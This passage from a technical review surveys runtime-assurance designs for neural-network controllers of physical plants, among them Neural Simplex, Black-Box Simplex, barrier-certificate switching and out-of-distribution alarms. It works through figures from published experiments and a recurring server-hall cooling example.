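In the building trials by Luo and colleagues, the learned controller could not resume until an operator flipped a switch. The original Simplex was similar: once the decision module rejected a controller, the fallback kept control until somebody re-enabled the rejected one. This works for a faulty software upgrade, which engineers can remove and repair, but less well for a neural network, which may control the plant well almost everywhere and fail only in a few states that were rare in its training data. After a single failure, the plant loses all the benefit of the network for the rest of the run.

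A verifiable fallback can also be hard to find. If the plant and its limits are linear, a solver can find a fallback and the ellipsoid of states it can recover from, but no comparable general method exists for nonlinear plants. Engineers can often still verify a crude fallback, such as braking to a halt. A fallback that continues the task might need to be an optimiser or another neural network, which could be as hard to verify as the controller it backs up.

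### Returning control to the network

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem of a fallback that keeps control permanently once it takes over. The forward switching condition is the usual Simplex rule that the fallback takes over if the network's next action would take the plant out of the recoverable set. The paper adds a reverse switching condition, which determines when the network gets control back. This condition has to be stricter than the forward condition no longer holding, or control would switch back and forth between the network and the fallback.

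In one version, the decision module simulates the network running the plant for several steps and returns control to it only if the forward condition would stay false throughout. In a simpler version, the module waits until the plant is a set distance from the switching boundary. Neither version affects safety, because the module still checks every action against the forward condition after the network resumes control.

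A simulated rover used the simpler version. Its top speed was 0.8 metres per second, and its fallback could stop it from that speed within 0.2 metres. At top speed, the fallback took over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance was the 0.2 metres needed to stop, a required clearance of 0.2 metres, and 0.01 metres for gaps between sensors. The network got control back only at 0.81 metres, which allowed for another five steps at top speed.

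In the server hall, suppose cooling acts without delay, the module checks every minute, and a faulty network always turns the cooling off. The network may keep control up to 31.5 °C. If it also regains control at 31.5 °C, control switches every minute. If it must wait until the hall cools to 29.5 °C, control switches every five minutes. The fallback is in charge half the time in both cases, because the hall warms and cools at the same rate. The gap between the two temperatures reduces wear on the equipment but recovers none of the network's benefit, so operators should measure the number of switches and the time spent in fallback separately.

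### Retraining on the states where the network failed

The network has to improve for the plant to spend less time in fallback. In Neural Simplex, the network keeps proposing actions while the fallback controls the plant. A program simulates where each action would have led, without the plant carrying it out. The program then updates the network, using a large penalty if the action would have made the plant unrecoverable and an ordinary performance reward otherwise. Training therefore concentrates on situations the plant actually meets.

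Phan and colleagues' method does not train the network on the fallback's actions. In a pendulum experiment, they compared two ways of handling an unrecoverable action during training. Networks that learned from the fallback's replacement action made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that were penalized for their own action, after which the run ended, made no such moves. Hamilton and colleagues later found, consistent with this, that recording a wrapper's correction as the agent's choice was the worst way to train.

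The rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456 and was in control for 70,974 steps, an average of almost 16 seconds in each of those runs. That is slightly longer than an average test run of the original network by itself. Each of those steps produced one update. The researchers then tested the network without its fallback from 1,000 starting points:

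| Updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the results only show how well the network learned one course. Time-outs rose during retraining, which suggests that a partly retrained network can be safer but slower. Eight failures remained in 1,000 runs, so the rover still needed its fallback.

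The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A controller cannot take back an excessive dose, so the fallback stops the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback stepped in during 250 of the first 400 runs, but in none of the following 9,600. When tested without the fallback, the original network made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained network made no such move in any run.

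The recoverable set in this test accounted only for dangerously low blood sugar. Stopping insulin does not prevent high blood sugar, so a long period in fallback could harm the patient even though the guarantee held.

### A checked plan in place of a proved fallback

Neural Simplex still needs a verified fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking the fallback's plans as the system runs. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment.) The decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has found to be permanently safe: the plant stays within its limits if it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. Each control step works as follows:

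1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds further commands to make a complete plan that begins with the proposed one.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If it is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the stored plan remains.
4. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module keeps the rest.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that the stored plan is permanently safe at the start of a step. The module can replace it only with another permanently safe plan, so the plant carries out the first command of a permanently safe plan. The rest of that plan is permanently safe from the state the plant reaches, so the next step also starts with a permanently safe plan. If the system starts with one permanently safe plan, it never breaks a limit, whatever either controller proposes.

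Suppose the server hall is at 27 °C, the controller issues a command every five minutes, and cooling takes four minutes to take effect. The network proposes no cooling for the first step, and the fallback completes the plan with full cooling from the next step onwards. In simulation, the hall peaks at 31.5 °C, so the module accepts the plan. Five minutes later the hall is at 29.5 °C and the network again proposes no cooling. Under the new plan the hall would peak at 34 °C, so the module rejects it and orders full cooling, the next command in the old plan. The hall peaks at 31.5 °C, as predicted. If a bug had made the fallback add only 40 per cent cooling, the module would have rejected the first plan too, because the hall would have kept warming past its limit.

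The system also carries out the stored plan if the fallback produces no plan or the check takes too long. It tries again at the next step, so a slow computer reduces performance but not safety. The main controller regains command as soon as a plan that starts with its proposal passes the check. An earlier design, from *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), also stored a checked recovery sequence, but left the backup in charge permanently after using it.

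A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about usefulness. It shows that the main controller's commands always reach the plant provided that every command is recoverable, that the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the module accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback therefore causes needless interventions rather than accidents.

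The proof relies on an accurate model, a correct decision module and a safe initial plan. A stored plan can't respond to new measurements. If a gust pushes a drone sideways, the remaining commands don't correct for it, so the decision module must allow for a range of possible positions that widens with time. Some plants also have no command that is safe to repeat forever. For aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until a human can intervene.

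### Robots and F-16s that cross a circle

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation on groups that started around a circle and had to cross it. For robots, both controllers were optimisers that the researchers weakened by stopping their calculations early. A plan passed if the robots stayed at least 1.7 units apart and ended on straight paths that would never cross.

With seven robots, the fallback produced an unsafe plan at the eleventh step, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With 12, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times, but all the robots still reached their targets and no two came closer than 1.724 units. When the seven-robot model allowed for errors, calculating the possible positions took about two milliseconds, compared with a control period of 300 milliseconds.

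The F-16 study used a more detailed model, with 16 state variables for each aircraft. The main controller flew every aircraft straight across the circle, so they would have collided in the middle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu had involved only two aircraft. The table compares the networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

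| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but using the networks alone caused much larger detours. With 15, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout without being programmed to.

A half-foot margin is enough only in a simulation that matches the module's model exactly. Computing time is another obstacle. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. Faster code or parallel processors could extend that.

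### A switching rule from a barrier certificate

Where engineers do have a verified fallback, a formula can replace the simulation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula from a barrier certificate, a function h that proves the fallback safe. h is negative in unsafe states, and once h is positive, the fallback never lets it fall below zero. Safety filters use similar functions to correct commands, but this design, now called Bb-Simplex, uses h only to decide when to switch controllers.

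The module estimates what h will be at the end of the next control period, η, if the plant carries out the proposed command. It uses a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the present value and its rates of change:

ĥ = h + ηḣ + η²ḧ/2 + …

The designer also calculates λ, the largest error that truncating the series could cause. The fallback takes over if ĥ − λ ≤ 0, or if the plant is close enough to its operating bounds that it might cross them within one period.

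For a car approaching a wall, let h = 2ad − v², where a is the car's maximum braking deceleration, d is its distance from the wall and v is its speed. If h is positive, the car can still stop in time. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², so h is 600. The learned controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second. The first two terms of the Taylor series give an estimate of 360 for h after that half second, with an error of at most 6. Since h will be at least 354, the controller may proceed.

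As published in 2022, the test uses the estimate only for the end of the period. It could miss h falling below zero and recovering before then, although the safety proof assumes it would not. Applying the same bound throughout the period would fix this.

Control returns to the network when

h ≥ mη|ḣ|,

provided the plant is also far enough inside its operating bounds. At its present rate of change, h would then take at least m periods to reach zero. In the hall without a delay, h = 32 − T. With one-minute periods and m = 5, the network would regain control at 29.5 °C, as in the earlier example. This is a rule of thumb, because the network may change h faster than the fallback did. Damare and colleagues note that a rule guaranteeing m periods without another switch might keep the fallback in control longer than desired.

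They tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where a neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels. They report that it stayed safe even when an attacker interfered with the neural network. A journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to plants that have only an approximate model or more than one mode of operation.

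### Several fallbacks for one robot

A single fallback often must compromise between a large recoverable set and a quick recovery. In their October 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues gave their delivery robot two versions of a path-following controller as fallbacks. The slower one could recover from more states, while the faster one usually finished sooner. The learned controller may act if either fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the module can switch only to a fallback with a shorter guaranteed recovery time, which limits the number of switches.

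Each stored recoverable set covers a range of path curvatures. The module permits only the states that are recoverable for every curvature the robot could meet during a recovery, so it permits more states on a gentle stretch, where the sharpest bends don't apply. *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead enlarges the known recoverable set during operation by running new reachability calculations. Its case study is a car on a race track.

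Jäger and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs with each arrangement, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run. The robot had to stay within a metre of its path.

| Fallback | Average time in fallback | Average distance from path at takeover | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 2.82 s | 0.41 m | 0.98 m |
| Faster | 2.34 s | 0.39 m | 0.96 m |
| Both | 2.46 s | 0.44 m | 0.97 m |

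Using both fallbacks let the main controller deviate only a few centimetres further from the path before one of them took over. Recovery was almost as quick as with the faster fallback alone.

On the real robot, safety depended on how far ahead the module predicted. Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in a simulation that matched the model, but on the hardware it let the robot stray as far as 11 metres from its path, partly because the model left out effects such as wheel slip. With 0.5 seconds of prediction, each fallback by itself kept the robot within the limit, but the combination exceeded it three times in 43 interventions. These violations occurred when the module switched directly to the faster fallback, which had the smaller recoverable set. With 0.75 seconds, there were no violations in 70 interventions across all three arrangements.

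The researchers then let a neural network drive a city test route three times, with 0.6 seconds of prediction. Excluding false alarms at the start and finish, the fallbacks took over three times, for at most 1.05 seconds each. The robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. The short interventions are encouraging, but the 0.6 seconds came from experiments rather than a proof, so a different surface or a heavier load might require a longer prediction time.

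### How soon the fallback must finish

Classical Simplex guarantees that the plant stays safe under the fallback, but not that the main controller can soon take over again. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) adds a recovery deadline. The main controller works inside an inner region, and the fallback must return the plant there within a set time while keeping it inside a larger safe region. The method produces several fallbacks that run at different rates and switches between them to limit the use of computing resources.

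A deadline reduces the set of states from which the fallback can recover in time. Suppose the server hall has to cool to 27.5 °C before the learned controller can resume. If the fallback takes over at 30 °C, the hall warms to 32 °C before the chilled water arrives, then takes nine minutes to cool, for a total of 13 minutes. To meet a ten-minute deadline, the fallback has to take over before the hall passes 28.5 °C.

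A controller that adapts during operation may need its own deadline, because its performance can get worse before it improves. If the fallback took over at every dip, the controller might never finish adapting. With checks every minute, the hall's operators could let it spend up to 20 minutes between 27.5 and 29.5 °C, where the fallback can still recover, and switch to the fallback if it took longer. The deadline would limit the harm from a failed adaptation, and the 29.5 °C threshold would still protect the hall.

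Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, prove how fast their fallback recovers. Around the path it follows, they compute a tube of states in which the plant's distance from the path shrinks at a guaranteed rate. If the switch happens at time τ,

distance at time t ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) × distance at time τ.

In their simulated drone, γ was 0.14 per second, so the guaranteed bound halved every five seconds. Their module can also switch before the last safe moment. It predicts the plant's path under the main controller and searches for a good time to switch while the plant is still in the tube. Switching anywhere in the tube is safe, so a poor choice of time affects only performance.

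The drone had to fly past obstacles of uncertain size in 20 trials. It avoided every collision with both the switch and a filter based on the same fallback, but it arrived 22.5 per cent sooner with the switch. With a standard barrier filter, it crashed every time because the obstacles were larger than in the filter's model. Those crashes mainly show the danger of using a wrong model.

The researchers also tested a simplified version on a full-size racing car in the rain, at up to 20 metres per second. The main controller followed an aggressive line around the track and the fallback followed a cautious one. The car attempted eight recoveries in 30 minutes, and all succeeded. The researchers did not describe either controller as a neural network, though the method would allow one. Eight successes without a failure are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 31 per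 cent. The case for the method's reliability therefore depends mostly on the proof and its assumptions about the car.

### Capability and authority

The October 2026 research agenda by Zheng and colleagues describes Simplex as a way to limit a learned controller's "operational authority", which they distinguish from its capability. A large model may be able to interpret a scene and plan a drone's landing better than any verified program, but it is allowed to act on the plan only while the conditions for safety hold. Improving the model is not enough to justify giving it more authority, which requires better evidence, such as a larger proven recoverable set.

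A system can also reduce the learned controller's authority in stages as uncertainty grows. It might first tighten its operating limits, then block individual actions, and finally hand control to the fallback. Zheng and colleagues caution that thresholds calibrated by testing are not formal guarantees. They propose an agenda and report no experiment, so they give no figures for how often such a system would intervene.

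The idea depends on the monitor having the right information. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the perception software misses a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally correct but based on an inaccurate scene. The decision module would then leave the learned controller in control, and a verified fallback using the same scene might not brake for the pedestrian either.

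## 2020 to 2026: switching when the learned controller is uncertain

Most of the decision modules described so far switch controllers when the plant nears a limit. They could also switch when the learned controller receives out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data. A neural network still issues a command for such an input, but the command doesn't show that it may be little better than a guess.

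Switching when the network is uncertain can happen earlier than switching at a temperature threshold. Suppose the server hall is at 24 °C when a heatwave produces readings unlike any in the network's training data, and the network turns off the cooling. A module that checks the temperature against the 27.5 °C threshold every five minutes will switch after ten minutes, at 29 °C. A module that also checks the network's inputs could switch immediately, at 24 °C.

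But an alarm for unfamiliar inputs can't establish whether a command is safe. An unfamiliar input may be harmless, such as an unusual wind speed that has no effect on the hall. A familiar input can also lead to a dangerous command if the network learned the wrong response to it. The temperature rule is based on a calculation showing that full cooling still works at 30 °C. No comparable result shows that a network is right whenever its inputs look normal, so a lack of alarms is no reason to relax the temperature rule.

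Detecting unfamiliar inputs matters more when a network estimates the plant's state from camera images, because unfamiliar images can corrupt the estimate that the decision module uses.

*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes combining monitoring based on reachable states with monitoring based on statistics. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a monitor that assesses the learned components' uncertainty, but the system hands over control when the vehicle nears the boundary of a precomputed safe region. The rover and pendulum in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* had no detector for unfamiliar inputs, and Nesti and colleagues left adding one to future work.

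### A runway network trained at the wrong time of day

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration that Collins Aerospace built on a Boeing taxiing system with support from DARPA. A neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and the steering relied on this estimate.

The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only afternoon images for one version, which they tested at noon, and only morning images for another, which they tested at 4 p.m. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position without the network, one from GPS velocity, another by finding the centreline with conventional image processing, and the third from acceleration measurements. The system used whichever estimate it rated most accurate at the time.

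From that estimate, the system predicted how far the aircraft would stray and commanded it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe with both badly trained versions. The demonstrations used chosen defects, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would fail.

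The aircraft slowed or halted because of its predicted position. A fourth monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, but the engineers used it only to help decide when the aircraft could resume. This is a sensible use for an imperfect detector, because a false alarm can prolong a stop but cannot cause one, and the position monitors still operate if the detector misses unfamiliar images.

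Cofer also asks whether engineers can make the monitors and the fallback easier to verify than the network. GPS and acceleration measurements made this feasible for the runway task. It would be harder for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, because no simple sensor provides the same information.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment that more data would not remove. A detector has to isolate the epistemic part to recognize unfamiliar inputs. For example, passing clouds make solar power hard to predict even for a well-trained network, so a detector that reacted to all uncertainty would raise an alarm on every cloudy day.

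One way is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much they disagree, as the filter in the building trials by Luo and colleagues did. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, does this for a controller that runs a local power grid. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the controller's future performance. The two uncertainties are then

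epistemic = average of W(Pᵢ, P̄)²
aleatoric = average of Var(Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is one prediction, P̄ is a central distribution computed from all of them, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If the distributions have the same shape, W is simply the difference between their means.

If five networks each predict a cost of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the aleatoric uncertainty is 100, the square of 10, and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If they instead predict costs of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 with the same standard deviation, the aleatoric uncertainty is still 100, but the epistemic uncertainty rises to 200.

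Networks can also agree and be wrong. If they predict temperatures fᵢ with an average of f̄, and the true temperature turns out to be y, then

average of (fᵢ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)².

Before the outcome is known, the detector can calculate only the first term on the right, the disagreement. Suppose three networks predict that the server hall will reach 26.9, 27.0 and 27.1 °C, but it reaches 31 °C. Their predictions differ by about a tenth of a degree but are about four degrees too low. This could happen if all their data came from mild days, when the chiller always kept up, and they extended the same trend to a day too hot for it. Zhang's training method rewards the networks for differing, which helps prevent them from all converging on one answer, but it cannot supply information that is missing from all their data.

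A detector can instead use reconstruction error. Engineers train a network called an autoencoder to compress each ordinary input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Inputs that it rebuilds badly are probably unfamiliar. Suppose a cooling system's return water is always 5 °C warmer than its supply water, so one number can describe both. If the readings are 7 and 16 °C, the best reconstruction is 9 and 14 °C. The large error shows that the combination is odd, even if each reading is within its usual range. But a simple autoencoder would rebuild readings of 20 and 25 °C perfectly, because they fit the pattern, even if the water had never been that warm.

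Measuring the distance to the training data would catch that case. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. With one noise-free training example at a distance r, the variance of its prediction is

σ²(1 − e^(−r²/ℓ²)),

where σ² is the variance far from any data and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. If ℓ is 2 °C, the variance is 6 per cent of its maximum half a degree from the example and 98 per cent four degrees away.

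The designer or a learning program has to choose a scale for each input, because a one-degree change in temperature may matter more than a one per cent change in humidity. Another difficulty, Zhang notes, is that with many inputs, most points tend to be about equally far from each other.

### Setting the alarm threshold

All these detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold so that the error rate has a known limit. It treats the detector as a black box, so a poor detector still gets a valid threshold but misses more of the inputs that should raise an alarm.

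Suppose engineers collect 199 scores from normal operation and want false alarms on at most 1 per cent of normal inputs. They sort the scores and use the one in position

(199 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 198

as the threshold, counting from the smallest. An alarm sounds if a new score is higher. If the new input comes from the same conditions as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 200, or 1 per cent. With fewer than 99 scores, even the largest would be too low to guarantee this rate.

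The 1 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. Some sets of 199 scores give a threshold that is too low, and there is about a 9 per cent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 2 per cent.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that new data resemble the calibration data. If the engineers recorded a score every five minutes, 199 scores would cover less than 17 hours. A threshold based on data from one day in March could cause constant alarms in July. Wear can have the same effect more slowly, as a clogged filter or an ageing pump changes how the plant responds to commands. Recalibrating a sensor can shift all its readings at once, even though the plant has not changed.

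Small shifts matter because the threshold is far out in the tail. If the normal scores follow a bell curve and wear raises them all by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 to about 9 per cent. A shift in the other direction would reduce false alarms but could hide real problems.

Engineers can keep updating the calibration data, but then the detector may gradually start treating a failing pump as normal. They also have to recalibrate after retraining the learned controller if the score depends on its networks. Zhang calibrates each trained model separately because the models' uncertainty scores are not on the same scale. For a controller retrained daily, as in the building trials, this would require a new threshold every day.

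### Three needless handovers a day

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would cause

288 × 0.01 = 2.88

false alarms, or about three a day and more than 1,000 a year. If each one put the plant in fallback for an hour, the plant would lose the learned controller's benefits for about 12 per cent of the time. If genuine problems occurred once a month, operators would get about 86 false alarms for each real one, and they might well start to ignore them, as the designers of Auto GCAS feared that pilots would turn off a system that interfered too often.

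There may be fewer handovers than false alarms, because consecutive readings tend to be similar. If false alarms came in runs of 12, each lasting an hour, the same 1 per cent rate would cause a handover about every four days.

Reducing false alarms to one a month requires a false alarm rate of 1 in 8,640 readings. Conformal prediction would need at least 8,639 calibration scores for this, or 30 days of readings, and those days would have to be representative of the rest of the year. Another option is to require two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would happen by chance only once in about 35 days. But false alarms tend to cluster, so a second is much more likely after a first, and the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the response by five minutes.

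### Sounding the alarm in time

For the switch to keep the plant safe, the alarm must sound while the plant is still in the recoverable set. In the server hall, with a four-minute cooling delay, that means no later than 30 °C. If the network turns the cooling off when conditions become unfamiliar, and the detector takes D minutes to respond, the hall is safe only if its temperature at the start, T, satisfies

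T + 0.5D ≤ 30.

If readings arrive every five minutes, a detector that reacts to the first unfamiliar one can protect a hall that starts at up to 27.5 °C. If the detector waits for two unfamiliar readings in a row, the highest safe starting temperature falls to 25 °C. A separate temperature check can make up for a late alarm, provided the thermometer works.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers vehicles that have no such independent check because they rely on a neural network to estimate their position. The controller continually calculates a normal plan for the task and a fallback plan that must end somewhere safe, using only the sensors that still work if the network fails. Both plans must start with the same command, so that if an alarm sounds one step later, the vehicle can follow the rest of the fallback plan.

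This requirement changes how the vehicle behaves before anything fails. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land safely, and crossed only when it had found a fallback plan that ended on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed crash-landed on the road.

Sinha and colleagues then simulated an aircraft that followed a runway using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. They added an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images, and a fallback that braked the aircraft to a stop. They counted the network's estimate as a fault if it was wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees.

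They calibrated the alarm on faults instead of normal operation, so that it limits missed alarms. With 99 recorded faults and a tolerance of 5 per cent, for example, the alarm sounds at any score at least as high as the fifth smallest fault score. For n faults and a tolerance δ, the guarantee is

chance of missing a fault ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the faults in operation differ from those in the calibration data, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. In the example, the limit is 6 per cent if TV is 0 and 16 per cent if it is 0.1. Successive images from one run are too similar to count as independent evidence, so the researchers used only the first fault in each run.

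The alarm was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 others. The rate of missed faults stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for tolerances as low as 5 per cent. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs that the fallback interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure.

These results are unusually good for both safety and false alarms, but the test runs came from the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so TV was zero. Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can tightly bound TV without further assumptions. The method therefore suits operators who can make trial runs in the new conditions, and is much less useful in unforeseen conditions. It also had no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

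### Tests on buildings and a power grid

Ding and colleagues measured an ensemble's errors on inputs that are rare in its training data. They trained it on more than three years of simulated data from a five-zone office building. Its predictions of room temperature were wrong by 0.29 °C on average, but consistently by more than 1 °C when a room was above 32 °C. With nearly four years of data, 2.1 per cent of predictions were still wrong by more than 2 °C, because the building's ordinary controller had kept the rooms within a narrow temperature range for nearly all of that time.

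The large errors also came in runs. In 68 to 89 per cent of cases, one large error immediately followed another, which implies an average run of three to nine predictions. Predictions were 15 minutes apart, so an average run would last from 45 minutes to a little over two hours, and a controller cannot count on the next prediction to correct the last.

The CLUE controller uses the Gaussian process instead. It simulates many possible plans and discards any whose first action has an uncertain result. If none remains, the building's default controller takes over. In simulations of the office in three cities, CLUE reduced violations of the comfort limits by an average of 12 per cent compared with earlier learned controllers, and used about the same energy. It also needed only seven days of data from the building, because it had learned from other buildings which inputs matter. The modest reduction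 was measured for the whole controller, so it does not show how much switching to the default contributed.

In *Safe operation of online learning data driven model predictive control*, Stoffel, Henkel and colleagues (2023) measure how far a simulated building's current conditions are from the nearest training examples, and switch to a fallback controller when the conditions are unfamiliar. They keep retraining the networks during operation, so the range of familiar conditions grows. Each handover provides new training data, much as in Neural Simplex, but these data show only how the building responds to the fallback's commands.

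Zhang gives more detailed figures from a simulated low-voltage grid with 907 connection points. The learned controller set generators, batteries and other equipment. The fallback was an optimiser that chose the commands that were cheapest at that moment and kept the grid within its limits. The unfamiliar days included demand surges, solar panel failures, real consumption data from London and deliberately falsified measurements.

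With an ensemble of 11 networks and a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the unfamiliar days, the detector also flagged 5.8 per cent of ordinary ones, or about 21 days a year. Four detectors based on distance or density did about as well, flagging between 5.9 and 8.4 per cent. But the ensemble was much better at identifying the days on which the learned controller did badly. Zhang ranked the days by each detector's score and by how much the controller's performance suffered, then measured how well the rankings matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The ensemble scored 0.61 and the other detectors between −0.22 and −0.16. For violations of the grid's limits, the ensemble scored 0.46 and the others no more than 0.11.

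The likely reason is that the ensemble's networks predict how well the controller will perform, while the other detectors measure only how unusual the inputs are, and an unusual day can be easy to manage. An operator who wants to avoid needless handovers should therefore test how well a detector predicts harm, as well as how well it detects novelty.

Zhang also tested the complete system. Zhang set the detector's threshold using days when the learned controller had done much worse than a reference controller, and varied the share of these days that the detector was allowed to miss.

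| Share of bad calibration cases missed | Test days handed to the fallback | Excess violation cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Handing over the same number of days at random would remove about 76 and 62 per cent of the excess cost, assuming the fallback removes all of it on the days it handles. The detector clearly does better than chance, but most of the benefit comes from using the fallback so often. An operator who has to run the optimiser on three days out of four might reasonably question whether to use the learned controller at all in such conditions.

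All three of these studies used simulated plants, as did most of the data-centre studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed.

### Responding to an alarm

A full handover is a drastic response to an alarm that is often false, so designers have looked for milder responses. Suppose the server hall is at 27 °C with a four-minute cooling delay. The network has been setting cooling to 40 per cent for some time, but its latest command is for none, and the alarm sounds.

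| Response | Effect on the hall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | Warms slowly and reaches 32 °C after 50 minutes | The command may not suit the new conditions |
| Allow only commands of at least 50% cooling | Levels off at 27.4 °C | Someone must know in advance which commands are safe |
| Average the network's command with the fallback's | Levels off at 27.4 °C | An average of two safe commands can be unsafe |
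| Hand over to the fallback | Peaks at 27.4 °C, then cools | Loses the learned controller's benefits |
| Ask an operator and let the network continue | Stays below 32 °C only if the operator orders full cooling within about nine minutes | The operator may be busy or used to false alarms |

Holding a setpoint is safer than holding a command such as a fan speed or valve position, because with a fixed setpoint the local controller keeps adjusting the cooling to reach it.

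Averaging works in the hall because more cooling is always safer. It can fail when a dangerous choice lies between two safe ones. For example, a car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, but averaging the two would send it straight into the obstacle.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) describe a system that tries another network before switching to the fallback. They tested two networks that guide an aircraft along a runway in simulation. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline. The other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. The monitor uses such test results to choose a network that works in the current conditions, and switches to the fallback only if neither does. It can phase out the old controller gradually, and its rules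 prevent switching back and forth. The scheme helps only if the networks fail in different conditions, and the evidence that the replacement is safe comes from tests, not proof.

An operator can know things that a detector can't pick up, such as that a technician has just replaced a sensor. A check by an expert, like the one in the DCVerse system by Zhang and colleagues, suits decisions that can wait. In the hall, it would be safer to raise the minimum cooling to 50 per cent as soon as the alarm sounds and then call the operator. If the computers produce no more heat than expected, the temperature stays steady however long the operator takes to answer, and a false alarm uses only a little extra cooling.

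## 2020 to 2026: safety filters when sensors are wrong or attacked

A safety filter calculates its corrections from the plant's measured state, which can differ from the true state that the safety limits apply to. Most filter designs assume the two are equal. From 2020, researchers designed filters for plants whose state is estimated by an imperfect neural network, and later for plants whose sensors an attacker can falsify. Protecting the computer from intruders does not solve the problem of falsified sensors, because an intact program will still process the false data.

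### A thermometer that reads one degree low

In the server hall without a cooling delay, the barrier condition with α = 0.1 requires cooling of at least 0.5 − 0.1(32 − reading). If the thermometer reads one degree low, the reading is T − 1 and the condition becomes

u ≥ 0.5 − 0.1(33 − T).

If the learned controller never proposes any cooling, the filter supplies only this minimum. The hall warms at 0.1(33 − T) degrees a minute and settles at 33 °C, but the reading never passes 32 °C, so the filter records no violation.

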